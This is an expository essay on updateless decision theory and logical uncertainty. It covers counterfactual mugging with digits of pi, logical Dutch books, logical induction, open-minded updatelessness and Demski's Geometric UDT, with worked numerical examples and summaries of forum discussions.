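Critch's rule multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave in advance to what happens. Ann and Ben used this rule to decide who got the boat in late August, with a football match as the observation. Suppose they use a mathematical conjecture instead, and Ann gives it a probability of 0.9 and Ben 0.3. If someone proves it, the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's goes from 1:1 to 3:1, and Ann gets the boat although Ben values it twice as much.

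All the numbers are the same as for the match, so Ben again had reason to prefer this policy to a coin toss for the boat. But the case in which he expected to get the boat was impossible from the start. After the match, an impartial observer could still think Ben's estimate had been reasonable and that he was unlucky. Here, an observer who knew the proof could have told Ben before he signed that he was certain to lose.

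Critch's theorem assumes that the parties have finished learning from each other. This is a stronger condition for mathematics than for football, because Ann can show Ben a proof and he can check it without trusting her. If she does, both give the proved statement a probability of 1 and their weights stay equal. If she hides the proof until they have signed, her weight rises to more than three times his. The rule therefore gives a party a reason to hide proofs. It also shifts influence towards whoever has more time and computing power, although neither makes that party's goals more important.

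Ben's weight can depend on how someone words the result. Suppose that, like Clara, he gives 0.5 to a digit being odd and 0.4 to an equivalent claim about a sum. The rule multiplies his weight by 0.5 if the computer reports on the digit and by 0.4 if it reports on the sum. If the computer proves something that neither party had considered, neither has a probability to multiply by. Reverse Bayesianism suggests keeping the ratio between their weights the same, although Karni and Vierø did not propose it as a rule for weights.

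If a party to the agreement accepts a faulty disproof of a theorem and gives the theorem probability zero, it permanently loses all its weight when someone proves the theorem. The parties should therefore keep a little doubt even about proofs they have checked, but the ordinary probability axioms do not allow such doubt. To apply the rule to mathematics at all, they need another way, such as logical induction, to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has proved yet.

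## Policies chosen before a calculation, 2009 to 2018

An agent that pays Omega after a coin toss ignores the result of the toss when it decides. If a digit of pi that the agent can calculate replaces the coin, the agent has to ignore something it has proved, even though it uses proofs to compare its options.

The problem arose from what later writers called updateless decision theory, a decision procedure that Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent is a computer program that receives an input, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. It treats the universe as a larger program that runs the agent's program, and it works out what would happen in the larger program under each possible output, without ever conditioning on the input.

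McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version that scores whole policies:

1. List every policy f, meaning every way of assigning an output to each possible input.
2. Score each policy by the formula EU(f) = the sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E). Here E is a way the world might go, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of E, by the agent's starting beliefs, if the agent follows f.
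3. Keep the policy with the highest score.
4. When an input arrives, return the output that this policy assigns to it.

Scoring whole policies helps copies of an agent coordinate. Suppose two copies sit in rooms marked 1 and 2, each with a left and a right button, and each wins a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own output has no reason to prefer either button, but both copies win every time if they follow the policy "left in room 1, right in room 2".

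An agent can respond to evidence without conditioning on it. In one of Dai's examples, an agent must state a probability for red before each draw from an urn of five red balls and five white ones. A policy specifies the probability to state after each possible record of earlier draws. The probability it specifies after a single red ball matters only in the orderings that begin with red. The next ball is also red in four ninths of those orderings, so the best policy specifies 4/9, the same probability an agent would reach by conditioning.

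However, to score a policy, the agent has to know logical facts about what various programs will do. Dai called logical uncertainty an open problem and assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the probabilities. So the agent uses its mathematical knowledge, but not its observations, when it scores policies, and the scores can change if the subroutine runs longer.

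### A digit in place of the coin

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The payoffs are unchanged, with even in place of tails and odd in place of heads. Omega tells you that the digit is 8 and asks for $100.

If p is the agent's probability that the digit is odd, a policy of paying is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p),

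and a policy of refusing is worth 0. When p is one half, paying is worth 4,950. Once the agent has calculated the digit, p is 0 and paying is worth −100, so an agent that uses Dai's procedure with its latest mathematical knowledge will refuse. To pay, it must go on scoring policies with its old value of p and set aside a result it can prove. Any p above 1/101 would be enough, but an agent that has checked the digit on two computers will be far below that.

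In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), the decision theory researcher Abram Demski described a similar case, in which "dumb" agents that cannot calculate the digit do not want to become "smart" agents that can. Demski concluded that an agent of Dai's kind that keeps proving theorems will abandon its own plans, even though it never conditions on an observation.

### What Omega has to work out

Before handing over the $10,000 for an odd digit, Omega must find out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails", but this may not work with a digit. Suppose a program calculates the digit, then pays if it is odd and refuses if it is even. If the digit is odd and Omega just runs the program, the program pays, although it would never pay when Omega asked for money. Nesov's Omega therefore replaces the result of the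 calculation with "even" and runs the rest of the program, which refuses.

One reader asked whether Nesov would also pay if the game depended on whether 0 was even, and how Omega would then work out what he would do if 0 were odd. The reader concluded that the question has no objective answer because it depends entirely on how someone wrote Omega's program. Nesov replied that an agent's knowledge of a distant digit comes from a single procedure, which Omega can locate and change. He thought the same idea applied to the knowledge that 1 is odd, though the edit would be much harder because that knowledge affects far more of the agent's program.

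The choice of edit can decide whether mathematical knowledge helps or harms the agent. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a forum post based on a discussion with Demski, describes an agent that learns the digit before picking its policy. The results below use Nesov's payoffs, averaged over the odd and even cases.

| | Omega changes only what it tells the agent, after the agent has picked a policy | Omega changes the agent's calculation from the start |
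|---|---|---|
| Always pay on even | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Calculate the digit, then pick the best policy | 5,000 | 0 |

If Omega makes only the later change, an agent that finds the digit is odd can adopt a policy of paying at no cost, since Omega will never really ask it to pay. The agent collects $10,000 when the digit is odd and refuses to pay when it is even. But if Omega changes the calculation from the start, the edited copy finds an even digit and adopts a policy of refusing, so the real agent gets nothing.

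### Whether to pay

Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, argues for paying by describing an agent that must write its successor. The agent cannot calculate the digit of pi, but the successor will be able to. Omega will approach the successor, and the agent will receive the winnings or bear the loss. Writing a successor that pays is in effect accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent willing to bet on digits of pi at all should accept those terms. If the agent later does the calculation itself and refuses to pay, it acts against the instructions it would have given a successor.

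Slepnev inferred that the agent seems to need a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using no matter what it proves. He found this startling because the agent would have to keep caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 and accept bargains that help its copies there.

Those who would refuse to pay can say, as Ben did about the boat, that the prize was never available. One of Slepnev's readers, who leaned towards refusing, explained how this case differs from a coin toss. An updateless agent learns from an ordinary observation where it is among a fixed collection of possible worlds, but it can learn from a proof which worlds the collection contains. So the agent's early score for paying was an estimate, and the calculation has corrected it.

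A defender of paying can answer that the agent had to choose its successor's policy using the estimate, because it had nothing better. Ann and Ben were in the same position when they divided their land based on a digit neither could calculate, but unlike the agent facing Omega, they signed an enforceable contract.

Some arguments for paying do not rely on impossible worlds. Nesov suggested treating the position of the digit as random. If Omega picks a position at random, some positions have odd digits, and an agent that pays gains on average across all positions. This argument works as well as the one for a coin toss, but it does not help an agent that cares only about a single game with a fixed position, a case raised in the discussion of Slepnev's post.

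Demski reports another argument, from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. Omega learns what you would do by simulating you with a false digit. So when your calculation gives an even digit, you cannot tell whether you are the real agent or a simulated one whose calculation Omega has rigged. If you are the simulated one, paying loses no real money and earns the real agent $10,000. The argument requires a simulation good enough to fool you, and you would not have this doubt if Omega read your program without running it.

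Another difficulty is that if the digit is odd, both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" can be proved, because their shared premise is false. A participant in the discussion proposed that Omega should believe whichever statement has the shorter proof. This works if it is easier to prove what the agent does when told "even" than to calculate the digit. If the digit has a very short proof, both statements also have short proofs that don't depend on the agent's behaviour, so Omega can't learn about the agent by comparing them. On this view, a logical coin has to be harder to settle than the agent's own behaviour, so an agent doesn't need to pay when the coin is as simple as the value of 2 + 2. But a digit that is hard for an agent to calculate now may later become just as easy for it.

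*Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests that an agent should learn whatever Omega will keep fixed in its simulation before choosing a policy. Suppose Omega pays the agent $2 if a certain bit is 1, but only if the agent would pay $1 if the bit were 0. The agent can first look at another bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which matches Omega's bit three times out of four. Without looking, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the agent looks and sees 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. If it sees 0, paying is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, so it should refuse. Looking therefore raises its expected gain to 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625.

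This is Good's theorem on free information, applied to policies instead of acts. The result fails if Omega's simulation also changes the first bit, because the simulated agent would then see 0 and refuse. An agent that does not know what Omega will keep fixed still has to decide how much to learn.

### Selling at 0.50 and buying back at 0.60

An agent may have a reason to want fixed logical beliefs even if it never meets Omega. In the post *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, Demski argues that an agent will expect, judging by its present beliefs, to do worse if its mathematical beliefs change other than by conditioning, and so will want to change its own program.

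Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.50 to a conjecture today, and anyone who knows its program can predict that it will assign 0.60 tomorrow. Today a bookie buys from the agent, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if the conjecture is true. Tomorrow the bookie sells the ticket back for 0.60. The agent loses 0.10 whether the conjecture is true or false.

The change does not have to be certain. Suppose the agent will spend the night looking for a proof and gives itself one chance in three of finding a promising lemma. If it finds one, it will raise its probability to 0.80. Otherwise it will stay at 0.50, because it makes no adjustment for failed searches. Its expected probability after the search is therefore 0.60. The bookie buys the ticket for 0.50 and sells the agent a second ticket for 0.10, which pays 0.30 if the agent finds the lemma. The agent thinks both trades are fair.

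| | Bookie's profit on the conjecture ticket | Bookie's profit on the lemma ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma found | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 | 0.10 |
| No lemma | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

To avoid this, the agent's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If finding the lemma would raise the probability to 0.80, a failed search must lower it to 0.35, since 1/3 × 0.80 + 2/3 × 0.35 = 0.50. An agent that conditions on the result of the search meets this requirement automatically.

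### Proofs as news

Demski's work on logical Dutch books began with a bookie who knows no more mathematics than the agent. Against this bookie, the agent's probabilities only have to account for the contradictions it has already found, much as Hacking proposed for people. When the agent finds more contradictions, it should condition on the fact that its theorem prover found them, so it needs to have assigned a probability in advance to everything the prover might output.

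*Naturalistic Logical Updates* constructs such a prior. In Demski's model, the prover reports sets of sentences of which exactly one is true. "Clara's digit is odd" and "the matching sum is even" form such a set, but Clara gave the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, in effect, 0.6, which add up to 1.1. Demski requires an agent's probabilities for the sentences in a set to add up to 1 after the agent conditions on "it is provable that exactly one of these is true".

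The agent conditions on the existence of a proof, regardless of who found it. If it knows that another computer uses the same rules as its own prover, it should learn the same thing from a proof found by either one.

To build the prior, Demski imagines drawing sentences of arithmetic at random and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The consistency test uses only a simple logic of proofs, in which every provable sentence is true and a computer can always finish checking. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is kept. Many of the resulting collections contradict arithmetic in ways the simple logic cannot detect, so they describe impossible worlds. The agent can compute the prior as precisely as it likes, use it to score policies, and condition on proofs as they arrive.

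Demski had not shown that an agent with this prior would approach consistent beliefs as it learned more. The construction also did not guarantee that the agent would learn sensibly from a long search that found no proof, as the agent in the lemma example had failed to do.

*Is logic epistemically appropriate?* describes a more serious drawback of conditioning on proofs. Someone who chooses which proofs to show the agent can manipulate its probability for a conjecture, using proofs that give no reason to believe or doubt it. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to a conjecture A and 0.5 to an unrelated statement B, which is in fact a theorem. A troll shows it a proof of "if A then B". The agent rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had probability 0.25, so the probability of A falls to 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. A second proof of this kind lowers it to 1/5. The troll can raise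 it again with proofs of "if C then A", where C is false but the agent does not know it.

The agent believes that trolls pose no threat to it, because it expects them to fail to find the proofs they need about as often as it should. Demski argued that any prior a computer can calculate gives probability zero to all the facts of arithmetic taken together, so the agent may never learn to expect trolls to succeed. He thought people outside the agent should not accept its opinion of trolls. He considered giving up logic as a way of representing beliefs but expected it to remain useful.

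### Occasional departures from conditioning

The Dutch book may not matter much if the agent loses only a little. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, measures how much an agent can lose if it usually conditions but sometimes replaces its whole model. In his example, a person believes a coin is fair and then sees it land heads 100 times in a row. If her prior allowed only for a fair coin, she still assigns heads a probability of one half on the next toss after conditioning. She could allow for biased coins in advance, but that prior would still not cover a coin that alternated between heads and tails. Weinstein compares requiring her to list every pattern beforehand to making a chess player choose an entire strategy before the first move.

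Let α be the probability, by her starting beliefs, that she will ever make such a shift, and let M be the most that her bets after a shift can win or lose in total. Weinstein proves that no Dutch book can cost her more than αM. Until a shift she has only conditioned, so every bet she has accepted has an expected value of at least zero by her starting beliefs. She makes bets after a shift with probability at most α and loses at most M on them, so all her bets together have an expected value of at least −αM and cannot guarantee a larger loss. For example, if she gives herself a 5% chance of ever making such a shift and can win or lose at most $100 afterwards, no Dutch book can cost her more than $5.

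She does not need to know all her shifts in advance. When she begins to suspect a pattern, she can decide which future results would make her change her model and note how likely those results are under her starting beliefs, given what she has seen. She stays within the limit if these probabilities never add up to more than α.

Weinstein's theorem concerns data, and a computer's output is data, so the theorem also applies to an agent with coherent probabilities for that output. The limit is useful only if shifts are rare. A mathematician who rethinks her beliefs after every new proof has an α of 1. The agent that moves from 0.50 to 0.60 also has an α of 1, because its change is certain. The most it can lose on the ticket it buys tomorrow is 0.60, so the theorem's limit is six times the size of the actual Dutch book.

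### Logical induction

In 2016, Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which describes an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. They picture a market in tickets that pay $1 if a given sentence is true. Each day a theorem prover announces more theorems, and the market sets a price for each ticket, which serves as the sentence's probability. The traders are programs, each of which has to run in a reasonable amount of time.

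Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems announced so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market, although their algorithm is far too slow to use.

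The prices have many good properties because some trader could profit from any lasting mistake. They converge over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a sequence of distant digits looks random to every efficient trader, the price of "this digit is 7" comes close to one tenth, even though someone could eventually calculate each digit.

The market also comes to trust its own later prices. Its estimate today of a sentence's price at a later date approaches the sentence's price today. Given only that the later price will be above 0.7, the market should assign the sentence a probability of about 0.7 or more. An inductor's prices cannot keep moving from 0.50 to 0.60 forever in a way that an efficient trader can predict, because the trader could gain 0.10 each time and its total gains would have no limit.

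But 1,000 such mistakes would earn the trader only $100, so an inductor can make them and still satisfy the criterion. One could even choose its prices arbitrarily for the first million days and start the algorithm after that. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that, on any particular date, the agent's beliefs are safe from a Dutch book or its plans are consistent. A commenter on a later post by Benson-Tilsen added that some traders might predict badly on purpose to influence the agent's decisions, so at finite times one should not trust an inductor's judgement even on facts it has had plenty of time to learn.

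Omega also has no easy way to make an inductor believe in a false digit of pi. *Doubts about Updatelessness* explains that some of the inductor's traders calculate pi by well-known methods, others by undiscovered methods, and others in encrypted form. Omega would have to interfere with all of them, and then with everything else they affect. It could instead change only the calculations it recognised, but then two inductors with the same knowledge might get different rewards because one did its arithmetic in a more obscure way. The post concludes that the game is unfair and that impossible worlds of this kind do not exist.

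### Thin logical priors

Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, asks for a prior that would let an agent learn logical facts without wanting to interfere with its later self. An agent that is unsure of a digit has to give weight to worlds where the digit is odd and to worlds where it is even. If it later drops one set of worlds, it will make different trade-offs, as if its goals had changed. The agent could choose its policy from beliefs that stay fixed, but someone has to specify those beliefs. Benson-Tilsen calls the prior "thin" and lists four requirements:

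1. It must be updateless. The agent may spend more time computing the prior to greater precision, but this must not introduce new logical facts, meaning that it must not start to count against worlds where those facts are false.
2. It must know what policies lead to. To score a policy of paying, for instance, it has to recognise that Omega's prediction depends on the agent's program.
3. It must be able to learn from computations, so that the agent can make use of extra time to think.
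4. It must be thin and not merely small. A small prior is a fixed set of beliefs that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next. The agent never wants to change its plan, but an outsider can say only that it does whatever looked best at the start.

The first two requirements are in tension because a policy's consequences are themselves logical facts. A prior that gave every sentence a probability of one half would contain no facts about distant digits, but would be useless for comparing policies. A logical inductor contains a lot of information about the consequences of policies, but it fails the first requirement because its traders learn digits as it runs, without the agent ever conditioning on a result. After a calculation finishes, the inductor also provides no reasonable way to work out what its probabilities would have been if the result had been different. Demski's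 2016 prior keeps its starting probabilities separate from the proofs, but a troll can interfere with what it learns.

Benson-Tilsen allows the prior to contain some logical facts from the start. The agent will refuse to pay when Omega uses one of these facts as a coin, and it will never regret refusing, because it was never unsure of that fact. The prior might only need to be updateless enough that the agent does not modify its own program. Because people may disagree about what would happen if a theorem were false, a good thin prior might depend partly on human judgement and have no purely mathematical definition.

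### Running the market twice

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) offers a partial answer. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the inductor's beliefs at that point to choose a policy. The policy specifies how to act on the beliefs the inductor reaches after running for much longer.

Suppose Omega uses a digit that the early market cannot calculate and prices at 0.5. A policy of paying is worth 4,950, so the agent selects it and pays, although the later market's prices show that the digit is even. In an ordinary decision, the agent can use the early market to select the policy of doing whatever the later market rates best. An agent in Clara's position would then use what it learned about the digit to decide whether to buy the ticket. So the agent can learn from calculations and still honour the bets it would have made before them.

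The result depends on how long the early stage lasts. If it is too long, the early market's prices already reflect the digit, and the agent refuses to pay. If it is too short, the prices are still chaotic, and the agent may choose a foolish policy. Demski proves nothing about where to stop, and for this reason calls the method a "dirty trick". In the comments, he warned that an agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings that do not exist, while an agent that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate with others.

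The method fails outright on a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent must occasionally try actions at random, or it might never learn what they lead to. A troll will blow up a bridge only if the agent crosses it as one of these random trials. According to a proof that Demski sketches, the agent will eventually conclude, by reasoning about what it can prove, that crossing is always a bad idea. Shortening the early stage only delays that conclusion.

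Once the early market has chosen, the agent cannot change its policy. The policy may be good enough to include searching for better policies and imitating them, but nothing guarantees this, since the early market chose it with very little information. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow and still be consistent, and he doubted that this approach would lead to one.

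## Policies open to revision, since 2023

An agent can choose a policy from its earliest beliefs and follow it forever, but those beliefs may leave out a possibility that would have changed the choice. For example, a board-game player might settle on a strategy and then find out halfway through the game that she had missed a rule. She cannot condition on the rule because she never gave it any probability. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a new possibility.

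One concern in this literature is that artificial agents will commit themselves too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw away her steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. Agents that expect to play such games have a reason to commit before their rivals do, and so before thinking much about what those rivals are like.

A closed-minded agent ignores its discoveries and sticks to its original plan. It is dynamically consistent, but its plan may be bad, or impossible to carry out because a rule the agent missed forbids the next move. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of every possibility it knows of now. It then uses that prior to evaluate policies and follows the best one consistent with its past actions.

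The prior changes when the agent thinks of a new possibility, but not when it observes which of the listed possibilities has come true. Macé and colleagues would eventually like the prior to change also when the agent finds a better principle for setting priors.

### A predictor that dares

In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first but foresees exactly how she will respond. She gets 0 if she dares and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare. She assumes that it will dare only if it foresees that she will swerve. So she plans to dare whatever it does, and expects it to swerve.

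The predictor dares anyway. It now occurs to Alice that some predictors may be "crazy" and dare regardless of what they foresee. Let p be the probability she thinks she should have assigned to this at the start.

| Policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

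She should swerve if p is above 1/10, so she swerves if she gives the two types equal probability. But if she settles on p = 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5, so she keeps to that policy. She can work out that a normal predictor would have swerved, and therefore that she is about to crash. An open-minded agent ignores this inference, just as someone who pays Omega ignores the result of the toss.

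Open-mindedness also lets normal predictors exploit Alice. If one of them knows that Alice will settle on a p above 1/10, it can dare, which makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of manipulation. They define a safer variant, which returns to the old policy whenever revising it would let an adversary gain, but they prefer the exploitable version. They argue that Alice would have chosen to swerve if she had known about crazy predictors from the start.

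A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* who had earlier written about races to commit thought the race would start again, with agents now competing to do alarming things to influence one another's revised priors. A co-author replied that this only gives others a reason to tell you about possibilities you would have wanted to know about. The reply works if Alice's new p is about right. If she overestimates how many predictors are crazy, every normal predictor can make her swerve by imitating the behaviour that alarmed her.

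The rule is harder to apply to logical facts. Alice can think of crazy predictors without learning whether she has met one, but a mathematician may first think of a lemma by finding its proof. To be open-minded, the mathematician would have to set aside the proof and ask what probability she should have given the lemma beforehand. In the same discussion, the authors accepted that nobody knows how to set such probabilities, but said that every theory with a prior over logical facts has this problem. Reverse Bayesianism does not solve the problem, because it does not specify the probability of the new possibility.

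### Paying Omega every week

An early prior can cause trouble even when it leaves nothing out. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), Demski (2024) imagines that Omega asks for another $100 every week, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the agent would pay. By the agent's prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent pays for as long as Omega keeps asking. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

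One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* would pay every time for the coin but was inclined never to pay for the digit. A reviewer of the post similarly argued that an agent should keep its prior about physics but learn freely about logic. The reviewer believed that a formal criterion for such agents would lead them to learn in the way Demski wanted, but had not yet proved it.

Demski's other example is a prior that gives a 50% chance to being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on Earth as an updating agent would. An updateless agent that finds itself on Earth will refuse to pay Omega if the lizards' reward is large enough. One of Nesov's readers had imagined a similar predictor in 2009, but Demski draws a broader conclusion. An agent needs a wide range of possibilities in its prior to learn about the world, and some of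 them will be strange ones like Lizard World. People who say that an updateless agent pays Omega are therefore assuming a prior without such possibilities.

A commenter pointed out that an ordinary agent could also believe in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski thought the lizards were the harder problem. An updating agent can forget about them once it sees that it is on Earth. Another commenter suggested that lizards who reward opposite policies might cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger but did not expect everything to cancel.

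Demski then describes a rule called Eventual Learning. At each moment the agent acts on the beliefs it had at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward, so the agent eventually acts on everything it learns. If the delay is a year, the agent pays Omega for about 52 weeks and then stops. By its starting beliefs, this is worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400 if we ignore interest, but paying for two years would be worth twice as much. At the start, the agent would therefore want to commit itself to paying for longer, so the rule is not dynamically consistent. Demski uses the rule to show that an updateless agent can fail to learn in a way that seems bad, but he does not insist that a rational agent must follow it.

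An imaginary opponent in the essay says that an updateless agent ignores what it has learned only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that this reason comes from the agent's prior and is good only if the prior is good.

### Learning against committing

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness does not remove a basic trade-off. An agent that learns a digit of pi can use it in many later decisions. But once its choices depend on the digit, the agent can no longer cooperate with the version of itself that would have found a different digit, and it needs that cooperation to profit from Omega's game. The same trade-off applies to every fact the agent could learn.

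An agent that learns everything and then decides which facts to use cannot both keep the cooperation and stop relying on its early beliefs. If the decision depends on the facts, the agent's behaviour will vary with them and the cooperation fails. Otherwise, the agent is still relying on its early beliefs, this time about which facts are safe to use.

A defender of updatelessness can reply that an agent with a fixed policy may learn whatever it likes, because the policy already determines how it will respond. McClennen's resolute chooser can welcome free information for the same reason. But the agent chose that policy when it knew very little. Two updateless drivers who initially expect each other to give way will both commit to daring and crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does avoids the crash, but the other can take advantage of her. On Soto's view, open-mindedness helps an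 agent choose between partial commitments but does not remove this trade-off.

In the discussion of his essay, Demski proposed that the agent accept Omega's offer only some of the time, to gain part of the benefit without losing too much if the coin lands tails. A critic replied that for any single offer, the agent must still choose whether to act on what it knows. The two claims are compatible, as Demski recognized, because his proposal was about how often to accept across a series of offers.

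He had worked out one such division in the essay. The agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times because of a single coin toss.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 15,350 | 6,100,000 |
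| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 25,250 | 0 |

An agent that maximises its average wealth pays all five times. If it instead applies Nash's bargaining rule to its payoffs under heads and tails, with $0 for each as the disagreement point, it pays twice.

The outcome of the bargain depends mostly on that disagreement point. If the talks fail, the agent would presumably refuse Omega and keep its $500, whether the result is heads or tails. The tails side then has nothing to gain from any payment, so Nash's rule recommends none. Demski acknowledges that the paying side gets nothing in return in Omega's game, and asks the reader to imagine the payments as part of some larger bargain.

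### Puppies and rainbows

Demski turned the idea into a definite rule in *Geometric UDT* (2025), the latest of three posts on LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he edited in May 2026. The post considers an AI system that has to find out what people value. The system has two equally likely hypotheses, puppies and rainbows, and will be able to tell which is true within seconds of starting up.

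Suppose people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. A universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies and 0 otherwise, while a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 0 otherwise. Always making puppies has an expected value of 45, and always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. A policy of making whichever people turn out to value has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95. An updateless agent chooses this policy, so it behaves as if it had learned what people value.

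It behaves differently if people's values extend to universes that might have existed. Someone who loves puppies may want puppies to exist even in a universe where people prefer rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" and argues that they are hard to rule out. For example, a person might care about what happens inside mathematical structures, and mathematics contains descriptions of both universes. If each hypothesis counts both universes equally, the values are as follows.

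| Policy | Value if people value puppies | Value if people value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value in each universe | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each universe | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A plain updateless agent now always makes rainbows, however strong the evidence that people want puppies.

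Demski's rule treats the two hypotheses as parties to a Nash bargain. The disagreement point is the expected utility, under each hypothesis, of updating on the evidence and acting on the result. The agent chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that point, so the policy's expected utility is at least as high as that of updating under both hypotheses.

Here the updating agent makes what people value in each universe, so the disagreement point is (90, 100), with the puppy hypothesis first. By choosing at random between policies, the agent can reach any point on the line from (180, 0) to (0, 200), where

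u₁/180 + u₂/200 = 1.

This line is the frontier, and the disagreement point lies on it because 90/180 + 100/200 = 1. Neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the agent does what an updating agent would do.

Demski notes that the result of such a bargain always maximises expected utility for some prior, which he calls the fair prior, though it may differ from the agent's honest one. He does not calculate it for this case, but it follows from the table. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the two ends of the line must have equal weighted values, so 180w₁ = 200w₂. Since the weights add up to one, they must be 10/19 for puppies and 9/19 for rainbows. Always making puppies then has a weighted value of 180 × 10/19, or about 94.7, and so does each of the other three policies.

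Under the fair prior, the agent is therefore free to learn what people value but has no reason to. With slightly more weight on rainbows it would make only rainbows, and with slightly more on puppies, only puppies. Ann and Ben had the same problem with the chalk plot, where one pair of weights allowed every division of the land. The bargain does not break the tie either, because making the opposite of what people value also gives (90, 100). The agent needs a further rule, such as keeping the updating agent's policy unless a trade improves on it.

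When trade between the hypotheses is possible, the outcome may be less welcome. Suppose the puppy universe could hold rainbows worth 300 under the rainbow hypothesis, and the rainbow universe could hold puppies worth 270 under the puppy hypothesis. The disagreement point is still (90, 100). Making rainbows in the puppy universe and puppies in the rainbow universe now gives (270, 300). The gains are 180 and 200, and no other policy has a larger product of gains. So an agent that discovers that people love puppies will fill their universe with rainbows, as Fallenstein's Clippy filled its universe with staples. The policy scores 270 under the puppy hypothesis, but all the puppies are in a universe that the agent knows isn't the actual one.

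The rule also depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate parties in Nesov's game, each gets 0 without a deal, because an updating agent refuses to pay. Paying would leave tails with −100, so there is no deal and the agent doesn't pay. If a single hypothesis covers both results, paying has an expected value of 4,950, so the agent pays. The same holds if a digit of pi replaces the coin. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which makes the result less sensitive to the division, but no weighting allows a deal that leaves tails with a loss.

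### Objections to the bargain

One commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that always making rainbows was right in the second case, because if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which universe is actual, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds describe what people want. But he argued that if people have true values and the odds describe only their uncertainty about them, his rule is better by those values, whatever they are.

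This claim doesn't match the table. If people value puppies, his rule gives 90 and always making rainbows gives 0. But if they value rainbows, his rule gives 100 and always making rainbows gives 200. His claim holds if we count only the actual universe, which gives 90 against 0 for puppies and 100 against 100 for rainbows. But counting only the actual universe drops the assumption that created the problem. The commenter made much the same point, and Demski seemed to be starting to agree in a draft he attached to his reply.

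Another commenter suggested telling the system from the start to prefer that its own output match the values it observes, and not to care about other universes. That would restore the first case, in which an updateless agent learns without difficulty. In the post, Demski had already considered giving nosy hypotheses zero probability, but objected that human values may be nosy.

The post also raises the problem of hypotheses with exactly opposite values. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the only policies both can accept give each a gain of zero. The product of all the gains is then zero as well, however much the other hypotheses could have gained from trading. A commenter asked whether one such pair spoils the whole bargain, and Demski confirmed that it does. If the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy improves on the disagreement point for all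 of them. Demski suggests that the agent might then serve only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values.

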